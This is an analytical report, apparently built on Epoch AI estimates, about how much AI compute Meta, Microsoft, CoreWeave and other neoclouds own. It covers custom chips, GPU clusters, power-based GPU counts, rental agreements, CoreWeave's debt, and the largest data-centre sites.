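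Maia 200 came out only in January 2026, so the omission can hardly have distorted the 2025 figures. It could seriously distort the 2026 figures, because Microsoft could install 100,000 chips in a year and outsiders would have no way to count them.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta uses its own chips more narrowly. Most of its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) chips rank and recommend the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. This work uses a lot of compute and earns Meta most of its money. It suits a custom chip because Meta runs the same kinds of model at a huge scale and does not have to meet outside customers' needs.

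In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. That is consistent with the $987 million it spent in 2024 with Broadcom, which helps design them. If an MTIA chip costs about as much as Google's TPU v5e ($2,700), that money would buy about 365,000 chips. Meta probably bought fewer, since some of the money may have gone to development or networking equipment.

Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300 at the time of the disclosure, so Epoch AI thinks most of the chips are the older MTIA 100 and 200, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If the average is a fifth, 200,000 chips would be equivalent to 40,000 H100s, and 900,000 chips, about the most that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, would be equivalent to 180,000. Including them would raise Meta's total of 2.31 million H100e by 2–8%. Meta would match Amazon only at the top of that range,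 and only if Amazon had no Trainium3 chips.

Even slow chips can matter to Meta's AI research. When MTIA chips rank advertisements, Meta can train large models on the Nvidia or AMD GPUs that would otherwise do that work.

### Who buys AMD's chips?

Companies can also reduce their dependence on Nvidia by buying AMD's AI chips, called Instinct GPUs. Unlike Trainium or MTIA, these are general-purpose chips that anyone can buy, but a few companies have bought most of them. AMD's main AI chip in 2024 was the MI300X. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of the MI300X chips sold that year, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%.

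Epoch AI treats the first two figures as upper estimates. It finds it unusual for two customers to take 80% of a product's sales, and it is unsure how reliable Omdia is as a single source. It is also unclear whether Omdia looked for buyers beyond the few large customers it lists. Epoch AI accepts that Meta and Microsoft were the two biggest buyers. The shares apply only to the MI300X. AMD also sold a related chip, the MI300A, mostly for scientific supercomputers such as El Capitan, which uses 44,500 of them.

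Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought between 30% and 60% of the AMD chips available to non-Chinese customers in 2025. Meta owned roughly 460,000 H100e of AMD GPUs at the end of 2025, about half of them bought that year. If its share in 2025 was 30% rather than 50%, its total would be about 100,000 H100e lower. That uncertainty is larger than the one from omitting MTIA chips, unless Meta has well over half a million of them.

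Rated speed probably also makes AMD's chips look more useful than they are. AMD sold just over $5 billion of AI chips in 2024, equivalent to about 544,000 H100s by rated speed, or a little over $9,000 per H100e. An H100 cost about $28,000 that year. Customers would hardly have paid three times as much for the same rated speed from Nvidia if AMD's chips were just as useful. Part of the difference may come from Nvidia's better software, so a buyer like Meta, with good engineers and a few very large applications, can probably get more out of AMD's chips than most buyers can.

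Amazon does not seem to be a large buyer of AMD's Instinct GPUs. Some press reports say that AMD chips make up much of Amazon's fleet, but Epoch AI is not aware of any major Instinct purchase by Amazon or Google. Both companies considered renting out Instinct GPUs and decided against it because too few customers wanted them. AWS's partnership page for AMD does not mention Instinct. Amazon could still be using some internally, but the press reports may be confusing AI chips with AMD's ordinary processors, since AMD includes both in its data-centre revenue.

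AMD's customers have since placed much larger orders. In 2025 Oracle announced plans for two clusters, one with 30,000 MI355X GPUs and another with 50,000 of the newer MI450X by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also signed an agreement with AMD that year, and in February 2026 Meta agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. The first gigawatt alone would require several hundred thousand GPUs. Meta's agreement covers future deliveries, so the estimates for the end of 2025 include none of those chips.

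## What has Meta disclosed about its GPUs and clusters?

Meta has published more numbers about its GPUs than its rivals have. It has reported the sizes of several clusters (groups of chips wired together to work on one task) after building them. Its figures for the whole fleet are mostly targets that it has not clearly confirmed meeting. These fleet figures are still useful for checking outside estimates, and they fit Epoch AI's estimates better than they first appear to.

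| Date | What Meta disclosed | Plan or report? | Did Meta confirm it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Research SuperCluster, with 16,000 A100s | Report, by March 2024 at the latest | Yes |
| January 2024 | 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and nearly 600,000 H100e in all | Plan | Not clearly |
| March 2024 | Two clusters of 24,576 H100s each | Report | Yes, in 2025 |
| Late 2024 | More than 100,000 H100s for Llama 4 | Report | Probably, as 129,000 |
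| January 2025 | More than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of the year | Plan | Apparently not |
| September 2025 | Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster | Plan, with building under way | First phase finished by October 2026 |
| September 2025 | Hyperion, up to five gigawatts | Plan, from 2028 | Not due yet |
| October 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" of GPUs at Prometheus, about 1 million later | Report of the first figure, plan for the second | – |

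### From 16,000 GPUs to 129,000

Meta first described its Research SuperCluster in 2022. The machine has 16,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, and it helped Meta develop the language models Llama and Llama 2, according to Meta (2024). An A100 has about a third of the H100's rated speed, so the machine equals about 5,000 H100s.

The same announcement covered two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which Meta had built in late 2023. They were almost identical, but Meta used different networking technology in each so it could compare the two. Meta trained Llama 3 on clusters of this design. The cluster sizes are the most exact numbers Meta has given, and they cover chips already in place.

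In late 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, according to NADDOD, a networking supplier. Meta (2025) later reported building a cluster of 129,000 H100s within months by emptying five of its working data centres. It did not say that it trained Llama 4 on this cluster, but the size and timing are consistent with that.

The power figures for the two accounts are also consistent. Meta designed each of the smaller clusters to use all the electricity in one data centre building. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, so 24,576 of them need about 36 megawatts. If 129,000 H100s are spread over five buildings, each building has about 26,000, which need about 37 megawatts.

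### What did Meta plan for 2024?

Meta's best-known target dates from January 2024, when Zuckerberg said in an Instagram post that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and "almost 600,000" H100-equivalents counting its other GPUs, as The Next Platform reported. The other GPUs presumably included AMD's MI300, which Meta was also buying, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. In March, Meta repeated both numbers, saying it was "aiming" for them.

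Both are totals for the end of 2024, so they include chips that Meta already had. Epoch AI instead treats the plan as an intention to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) during the year. That would be about 12.5% of the 2.7 million Hoppers it thinks Nvidia sold in 2024. Omdia estimated that Meta bought only 224,000, or about 8%.

Much of this gap of 116,000 GPUs could come from confusing the number Meta owned with the number it bought in 2024. Meta had at least 49,000 H100s in its two new clusters at the start of 2024, so it needed to buy at most 301,000 more to reach 350,000. Omdia's figure would fit the plan exactly if Meta had started the year with 126,000. That is a little high but possible. Nvidia sold over a million GPUs in 2023, and if Meta's share was already 11%, it bought at least 110,000 of them, though some would have been A100s.

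Omdia may also have counted only part of the year, as Epoch AI suspects. If sales were even through the year and Omdia missed the last quarter, the full-year total would be 299,000 rather than 224,000, almost exactly what the plan required. The two explanations are probably not both fully correct, because together they would mean that Meta ended 2024 with about 425,000 Hoppers.

Meta may also have missed or exceeded its target. Epoch AI suggests that Meta may have bought more Hoppers than it planned, and fewer of the newer Blackwells, which hardly reached customers before 2025. Meta's 350,000 may also have included some rented H100s, which an estimate of its own purchases would leave out. Meta had signed a master agreement with CoreWeave in December 2023, a few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, but there is no direct evidence that the figure included rented chips.

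The 12.5% figure therefore should not be used as Meta's share of Nvidia's 2024 sales. Epoch AI's ownership estimates use 11%, which comes to about 300,000 Hoppers, or slightly more after allowing for Meta's discount. That is close to the total in Meta's plan minus the chips in the two clusters. But the plan does not rule out Omdia's lower number, because Meta has not said how many H100s it had outside those clusters at the start of the year.

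### Did Meta reach 600,000?

The closest thing to a confirmation is a slide that a Meta researcher showed at a conference in August 2025: "Just our NVIDIA GPU portfolio is over 600K H100 equivalents overall" (Bland, 2025, *AI Infra at Meta*). The slide cites Meta's March 2024 announcement as its source, so it may only repeat the old target in the present tense. Taken literally, though, the figure exceeds the plan, which needed AMD's chips to reach nearly 600,000.

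The 129,000-GPU cluster is better evidence, but only for part of the planned 350,000 H100s. It and the two earlier clusters had about 178,000, just over half. The rest could easily have been in smaller groups across Meta's data centres, running jobs such as recommending posts.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 823,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well above Meta's target. About 603,000 of these were Nvidia chips and 220,000 were AMD chips. Meta may have bought more than it planned, but the deployment lag could also explain the difference if Meta counted only installed chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about three-quarters of Meta's compute was running at the end of 2025. If the fraction was the same a year earlier, about 610,000 H100e were running.

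### The target of 1.3 million

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta would bring about one gigawatt of compute online that year and "end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs", according to the post quoted by TechRadar. He expected capital spending of $60–65 billion. Meta spent $72 billion, which makes it more likely that the company reached its target, but it does not appear to have confirmed this.

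Zuckerberg was counting GPUs of every speed, and many of the newest ones are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. That would explain why his figure of 1.3 million is so far below Epoch AI's estimate of 2.31 million H100e for the end of 2025.

Converting Epoch AI's estimate back into GPUs gives a very similar number to Zuckerberg's:

- Meta had about 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. These were mostly Hoppers, so they were roughly 600,000 GPUs.
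- It added about 1.25 million H100e of Nvidia chips in 2025. If they were all as fast as the GB200, that was about 490,000 GPUs.
- It had about 460,000 H100e of AMD chips. At 1.3 to 2.5 H100e each, depending on the model, that was between 180,000 and 350,000 GPUs.

The total is about 1.3 to 1.4 million GPUs. The power figure also fits, since 490,000 GB200s need about one gigawatt of IT power. This agreement gives some support to Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI does not list Zuckerberg's target among its evidence for Meta's share. The comparison is imprecise, because a slower mix of chips would raise the number of GPUs without changing the total compute. Some of the GPUs in the estimate had also probably not been switched on by the end of the year.

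### Prometheus

Meta's largest cluster is Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. In September 2025, when it was still under construction, Meta described it as a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several data centre buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby rented facilities.

Meta has completed the first phase of its Prometheus cluster and used it to train its Muse models, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). The cluster has "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", all from Nvidia. Some are GB200s, and Meta will soon add Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin.

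"Hundreds of thousands" of GPUs should mean at least 200,000, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s if they are all as fast as the GB200. That is more than a fifth of all the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025. The planned one gigawatt gives a rough upper limit. By Meta's figures, a set of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, so one gigawatt would run at most about 510,000 of them, equivalent to 1.3 million H100s.

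Lee and colleagues also expect Prometheus to have roughly 1 million GPUs at full scale. At 1.94 kilowatts each, these would draw about 1.9 gigawatts, not counting cooling, so either Meta has enlarged its plan since 2025 or it uses "gigawatt-scale" loosely. A million GB200s would match the compute of 2.5 million H100s, more than Meta's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, and Vera Rubin chips are faster than GB200s.

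More than 11% of the GPUs installed at Prometheus are idle because they have failed or are being kept as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which cites a report in The Register based on information from Meta. In a cluster of 200,000, that would be more than 22,000 GPUs.

Meta keeps so many spares because a fault in one server can stop a whole training job. When it trained Muse Wonder, its newest frontier model, an interruption occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job using 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta still achieved over 85% "goodput", a measure of how much of a job's time goes into useful work, in the main stage of training. Other owners presumably have similar losses, which is a reason to treat all estimates of holdings, not just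 Meta's, as upper limits on useful compute.

### Hyperion

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is larger and much further from completion. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that the site would have more than two gigawatts of capacity, and the announced cost at the time was $10 billion, as Data Center Dynamics reported. By September Meta expected Hyperion to start operating in 2028 and eventually reach five gigawatts.

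The cost has since grown to over $50 billion, according to *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes this as a baseline infrastructure budget. It can hardly include enough chips to fill the site, because even if cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the five gigawatts, the rest could power about 2 million GB200s, which would cost at least $66 billion at today's prices. Hyperion adds nothing to Meta's present holdings, and its budget gives little idea of how many chips Meta will buy for it.

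### Why does Meta also rent?

Until late 2025, Meta's own chips were a reasonable guide to how much compute it could use. Meta then signed large cloud agreements with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as these companies deliver capacity, but thinks the agreements were too new to make much difference by the end of 2025.

The CoreWeave agreements are the easiest to measure because CoreWeave has disclosed them to its investors. In September 2025 Meta committed to pay up to $14.2 billion through 14 December 2031, with an option to expand the order through 2032, according to TipRanks. *Meta Inks $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal With CoreWeave* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the order gives Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems. On 31 March 2026 Meta placed another order, worth about $21 billion, that includes new computing capacity, according to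 a CoreWeave filing published by Boardroom Alpha. Payments under both orders depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity.

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave charges about $3 an hour for a Blackwell GPU, or about $158,000 over six years. At that price, the first order would pay for about 90,000 GPUs, and the second for another 133,000 if it also lasts six years. Together, these GPUs would be equivalent to about 560,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025. As a large customer, Meta probably pays less than $3 an hour, which would mean more GPUs, but some of the money may go to storage and other services.

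CoreWeave owned only about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and had other large customers, so most of this capacity must have been for later delivery. The capacity counts toward CoreWeave's holdings.

The Google and Oracle agreements are harder to size. Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, but that increase includes more than cloud rentals. The second CoreWeave order, signed on the last day of the quarter, would account for about a fifth of the increase. Meta is also increasing its own construction and purchases. In April it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $125–145 billion, about twice what it spent in 2025.

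Meta may soon rent out chips as well. It is considering selling surplus compute to other AI developers, according to Morningstar's *Meta earnings*. In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced a top-level initiative called Meta Compute (Goldman, 2026, *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*). In July he hinted at starting a cloud business but gave few details (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*).

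## How many GPUs do CoreWeave and the other neoclouds hold?

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 781,000 H100s. By the end of September 2026 it had doubled the power of its running equipment, which suggests a fleet equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. The other neoclouds are much smaller, but there are dozens of them, and together they may own more than CoreWeave.

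### From megawatts to GPUs

CoreWeave is a good example of how to estimate chips from power, because it has published both for the same dates. In the filing it made before its stock-market listing in March 2025, it reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023. A year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. If it retired no GPUs in 2024, it added 197,000 of them and 290 MW, and Epoch AI divides one by the other:

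290,000,000 watts / 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU.

Nearly all of these GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because those chips made up 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 and CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwells until early 2025. An H100 or H200 draws up to 700 of the 1,472 watts, and the rest of its server and the network draw the remainder.

Epoch AI gets almost the same wattage per GPU without using CoreWeave's figures. A server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 it contains, and shared machines add 14%, for a total of 1,454 watts. The close match supports the estimate's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power and leaves out cooling. If its megawatts covered the whole site, each GPU should have accounted for about 2,000 watts.

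The figures for 2023 are also consistent. CoreWeave began that year with 17,000 GPUs, mostly older and weaker models that averaged 588 watts. Epoch AI assumes that it retired half of them during the year, which freed about 5 MW and left 65 MW for new H100s. That would power 44,200 H100s at 1,472 watts each. Adding the 8,500 old GPUs still in service gives 52,700, almost exactly the number CoreWeave reported.

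CoreWeave published its power capacity for every quarter of 2025, but not its number of GPUs. Its capacity rose by 490 MW over the year, from 360 MW to 420, 470, 590 and then 850 MW. The number of GPUs this capacity can power depends on their type. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 needs 2,080 watts of IT power and the newer B300 needs 2,258.

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them soon afterwards. It sets the delay at three months for the first half of 2025, but only about five weeks for the last quarter. A long delay became less plausible as CoreWeave grew. The 260 MW it added in the last quarter could power around 120,000 Blackwells, and storing those for three months would have tied up about $4 billion. CoreWeave also told investors that it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access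 to the buildings.

On these assumptions, the 490 MW held about 247,000 new GPUs, or one for every 1,984 watts. That average implies that about a quarter of them were H100s and H200s and the rest were Blackwells. Epoch AI adds them to the 249,000 GPUs from 2023 and 2024:

| | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2024 | 249,000 | 249,000 |
| Added in 2025 | 247,000 | about 532,000 |
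| Running at the end of 2025 | about 497,000 | about 781,000 |

(The GPU figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The GPUs added in 2025 are half of the fleet but provide two-thirds of its compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, which is narrow because Epoch assumes CoreWeave bought the same mix of GPUs as the market. CoreWeave was among the first to offer each new Nvidia system, so its GPUs may have been newer than average. If every GPU it added in 2025 had been a B200, the total would be about 845,000 H100e. If half had been H100s, it would be about 730,000, so an error in the mix changes the result by less than 10%.

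### Do the checks support the estimate?

Epoch AI checks its estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that an H100 or H200 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the available hours. With these assumptions, the estimate implies revenue of about $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.13 billion, according to W.Media's *CoreWeave’s AI-focused strategy drives record US$ 5 billion revenue* (2026).

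The match is less impressive than it looks, because most of the revenue came from GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed. On the same assumptions, the 249,000 GPUs it had at the start of the year would have earned $3.49 billion:

249,000 GPUs × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = $3.49 billion.

That leaves $1.44 billion of the estimated revenue for the GPUs added in 2025, compared with $1.64 billion of the actual revenue, which is 14% more. The two figures agree reasonably well given how rough the rental prices are, but the check is too imprecise to distinguish 247,000 new GPUs from 280,000.

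The second check uses the Abilene campus, which Epoch AI says had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. That is 864 H100e per megawatt. At the same rate, CoreWeave's 850 MW would give 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate.

This agreement is probably a coincidence. Abilene has GB200s, which do much more work per watt than the older chips that make up over half of CoreWeave's fleet, so its compute per megawatt should be well above CoreWeave's. It comes out lower because 590 MW appears to be the power of the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. Abilene's 510,000 H100e is about 200,000 GB200s, which need about 420 MW of IT power at 2,090 watts each. Multiplying by 1.4 for the overheads gives almost exactly 590 MW. Using IT power for both Abilene and CoreWeave, the calculation gives CoreWeave just over 1 million H100e. This is only an upper limit, because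 it assumes that CoreWeave's whole fleet is GB200s. The close match between 1,472 and 1,454 watts is better evidence.

### GPUs waiting for a building

Epoch AI also estimates how many GPUs CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed at the end of 2025. CoreWeave planned to double its capacity in 2026, and its spending plans suggested it would add 145–200 MW in the first quarter. If it bought GPUs five weeks before installing them, it would already have held about 40% of that quarter's GPUs at the end of 2025.

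Epoch AI puts these at 79,000 GPUs and CoreWeave's total at about 520,000, but the parts it lists (249,000, 247,000 and 79,000) add up to 575,000. The mistake is probably in the 79,000. Forty per cent of 145–200 MW is enough for only 27,000–37,000 Blackwells, which are equivalent to about 70,000–95,000 H100s, so the 79,000 looks like a number of H100-equivalents mislabelled as GPUs. If so, the total was about 530,000 GPUs. The figure of 497,000 running GPUs is safer because it does not depend on the 79,000.

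### CoreWeave in 2026

CoreWeave now reports both "active" power, which is what its running equipment uses, and "contracted" power, which also includes sites that are not ready yet.

| Date | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 470 MW | 2.2 GW |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW |
| December 2025 | 850 MW | 3.1 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW |

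The June 2026 figures come from CoreWeave (2026), and the September 2026 figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of September, CoreWeave had reached the roughly 1.7 GW of active power it had forecast for the end of 2026. It now expects to end the year with more than 1.85 GW.

An earlier CoreWeave forecast proved too high. In August 2025 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was on track for over 900 MW by the end of that year, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, but it reached about 850 MW. CoreWeave had lowered its guidance in November, according to Gerut (2025), *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*.

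CoreWeave switched on 850 MW between January and September 2026, which gives a rough idea of how many GPUs it added. If all of that power went to Blackwells, it added 380,000 to 410,000 GPUs, or about 1 million H100e. That would bring its running fleet to roughly 900,000 GPUs, or 1.8 million H100e. The same method gives about 1.5 million H100e at the end of June, close to the 1.4 million that Epoch AI estimates for SpaceX's Colossus sites at that time.

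CoreWeave may own many more GPUs than it is running. According to Global Data Center Hub, its capital spending in the third quarter was $14.5 billion, which exceeded its forecast because suppliers delivered equipment early. At $50,000 per GPU, that would buy 290,000 Blackwells, which need about 600 MW, but CoreWeave switched on only about 200 MW in the quarter. Some of the money will have gone to other equipment, but the gap is large enough that CoreWeave's stock of uninstalled GPUs has probably grown a lot since the end of 2025.

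CoreWeave's contracted power is a much weaker guide to its holdings, because about 2.9 GW of it was not yet active in September. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the US, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub expects grid connections and permits in India and Indonesia to be harder to get than the contracts were. Filling the inactive 2.9 GW would take about 1.3 million Blackwell GPUs, which CoreWeave does not own and would need up to $67 billion to buy.

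### How much do the other neoclouds own?

According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. An industry analyst calls Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius "neocloud giants" alongside CoreWeave, but Lambda and Nebius earn a small fraction of CoreWeave's revenue.

Epoch AI does not estimate these companies' holdings separately. It includes them in "Other", which came to about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in that category. This would give neoclouds other than CoreWeave roughly 1.5 million H100e or more. If the next 15 together really had less than CoreWeave's 850,000, the rest must belong to still smaller neoclouds or to ones outside the US and Europe.

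Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales are a reason to doubt CoreWeave's claim. These sales made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. That would buy around 600,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as CoreWeave added that year. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds outside the US own many of these projects, and Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. CoreWeave could still be larger than any 15 of its rivals combined, because some of the companies in the sovereign projects are not neoclouds. CoreWeave may also be comparing revenue or power instead of GPUs.

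On the other hand, "Other" may be too large. If SpaceX is the company that Nvidia reclassified in August 2026, several hundred thousand H100e in this category belong to SpaceX. The neoclouds' holdings have probably grown quickly since then. Nvidia's "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" customers, which include the neoclouds, provided 44% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

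A neocloud's power figures can overstate how many GPUs it owns. Crusoe, for example, developed the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus, but Oracle owns the GPUs there. An estimate of Crusoe's GPUs based on the power of all its projects would therefore include a huge number that belong mostly to other companies. Epoch AI notes that figures for the compute Crusoe owns outright are not easily available. The power Crusoe builds, the power it operates and the GPUs it owns have to be counted separately, whereas for CoreWeave the three are almost the same.

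Purchase records can also overstate how many chips a company holds. According to Epoch AI, most of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China appear to pass through server manufacturers and small Asian cloud companies. One allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. A count of Megaspeed's chips based on its orders would include chips that may be in China.

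### Why do neoclouds exist?

CoreWeave's revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), even though it competes with Microsoft and Amazon at a disadvantage. It pays slightly more than they do for Nvidia's servers and much more to borrow money, and it has no other large business to fund its data centres.

Part of the reason is that Nvidia wants neoclouds to succeed, so it does not have to depend on a few giant customers. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and is one of its customers, Fortune reported. At least some neoclouds get early access to new chips, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave made Nvidia's GB200 racks generally available in February 2025, soon after Nvidia's first large sales of them. CoreWeave says that in 2026 it was the first company to get Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, running and tested.

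Nvidia can be a neocloud's customer as well as its supplier and shareholder. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's researchers use compute from neoclouds, and that its cloud business reportedly runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds.

Customers also want GPUs sooner than the hyperscalers can supply them. Even hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Meta rent from CoreWeave. According to Global Data Center Hub, CoreWeave's management said that its prices rose about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter. It also said that older GPUs, from Nvidia's Hopper generation and the Ampere generation before it, cost 30–50% more to rent than in the previous quarter. These figures come from remarks to investors, not a published price index, but Oracle has also said that it rented out old GPUs for more than before.

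Prices for old GPUs are high, so CoreWeave is unlikely to have retired many. This supports counting all of its H100s as still in service. The high prices also help explain why lenders accept GPUs as collateral.

### Borrowing to buy GPUs

CoreWeave's business depends on loans tied to its customers' contracts. After a customer agrees to pay for capacity over several years, CoreWeave borrows against that contract to buy the GPUs, then repays the lender from the customer's payments. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* calls this "tying capital deployment directly to long-term contracted demand".

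CoreWeave says that in the second quarter of 2026 it arranged a $3.1 billion loan secured by its computing infrastructure. The loan is "delayed draw", so CoreWeave can borrow the money in stages as it needs it. The lenders may have a claim on the GPUs, but CoreWeave still owns them.

CoreWeave had $35.1 billion of debt at the end of June 2026. About $3.7 billion of this was "non-recourse", meaning that the lenders can generally claim only the assets behind the loan if CoreWeave does not pay. Lenders of the other $31.4 billion also have a claim on the company itself. Total debt rose to $46.9 billion by the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

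In the third quarter, CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest but had operating income of only $207 million, Dina reported. It lost $709 million overall. Yields on some of its bonds have risen above 16%, and its shares lost more than 40% of their value in about a month, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

Lenders trust CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself. According to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites, the company is preparing a loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks point to a yield of 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its riskier bonds. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields.

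CoreWeave is therefore looking for other funding, including from its customers. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. More than $3 billion of this is for equipment that is already running, according to Global Data Center Hub, which calls customers CoreWeave's cheapest lender. In the third quarter, the balance of customer prepayments rose by $2.1 billion, slightly more than CoreWeave's total cash from operations.

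Prepayments usually carry no interest, so they are a cheap way to raise money unless CoreWeave gives a discount in return. But CoreWeave has to provide the service later, after spending the customer's money. The $9 billion is also small compared with its planned capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026.

Wheatley reported that Intrator expects most of the capital for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. If so, Nvidia will help pay for purchases of its own chips. CoreWeave would still own the GPUs, but rising sales to neoclouds would be weaker evidence that the neoclouds can afford to keep buying.

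### How few customers does CoreWeave depend on?

Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a second customer provided 15%, according to Fortune. In 2023, the three largest customers together provided 73%, according to a copy of a CoreWeave filing in *Wiki/Primary documents*. CoreWeave says in the same filing that it expects to keep depending on a few large customers.

CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with other customers, including Meta and OpenAI. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for about 85% of its backlog (contracted revenue it has not yet earned). By September, no customer accounted for more than about 35%, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

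The largest customer's share fell because the backlog almost quadrupled, to $55.6 billion. Eighty-five per cent of the original backlog was about $13 billion, while 35% of the new one is more than $19 billion. CoreWeave could therefore have had more revenue depending on its largest customer than before, although losing that customer would have removed a smaller part of its future business.

By September 2026 the backlog had reached $132.5 billion, about ten times the revenue CoreWeave expects for the year. Customers owe this money only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available, so a late building can delay revenue while CoreWeave keeps paying interest on the GPUs. If a large customer left, CoreWeave could probably rent the GPUs to someone else at today's prices. That would be much harder after the shortage ends, especially if several AI developers cut their spending at once.

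## How large are the biggest single sites, and whose chips are in them?

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceX acquired with xAI. In November 2026 its chips were equivalent to about 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, whose database of large sites draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. Oracle's chips at Abilene came second, equivalent to just over 1 million H100s. Google owns more compute than any other company but has no site in the top five.

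### Why does it matter where the chips are?

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. Typically, each group of chips processes a different batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. All of them wait for the slowest chip or the slowest link, so developers want chips of similar speed, close together, on a fast network. A company with a million chips spread over fifty cities can easily use them to answer users' questions, but not as easily to train one model.

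Epoch AI's unit, the "data centre", is usually a campus, meaning a group of neighbouring buildings. The buildings are less than about 10 km apart and have the same chip owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A cluster of linked chips can fill part of a building or several buildings, so the figure for a site is the most compute a cluster there could have.

Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site in Memphis, shows why. It has three kinds of Nvidia chip, and Tom's Hardware reported that this mixture made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models. The site can't have been unsuitable from the start, because xAI said in February 2025 that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. At that time the site had only H100s and H200s, which have the same rated speed. The much faster B200s arrived that summer.

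A cluster can also extend beyond one site. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres with a single network that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to w.media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft has also linked the Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, and spread Fairwater over several regions to get enough power. Light takes nearly 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through optical fibre, over a hundred times as long as crossing a 10 km campus, so the two sites have to exchange data less often. Epoch AI says that clusters spanning several campuses are still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only at smaller scales.

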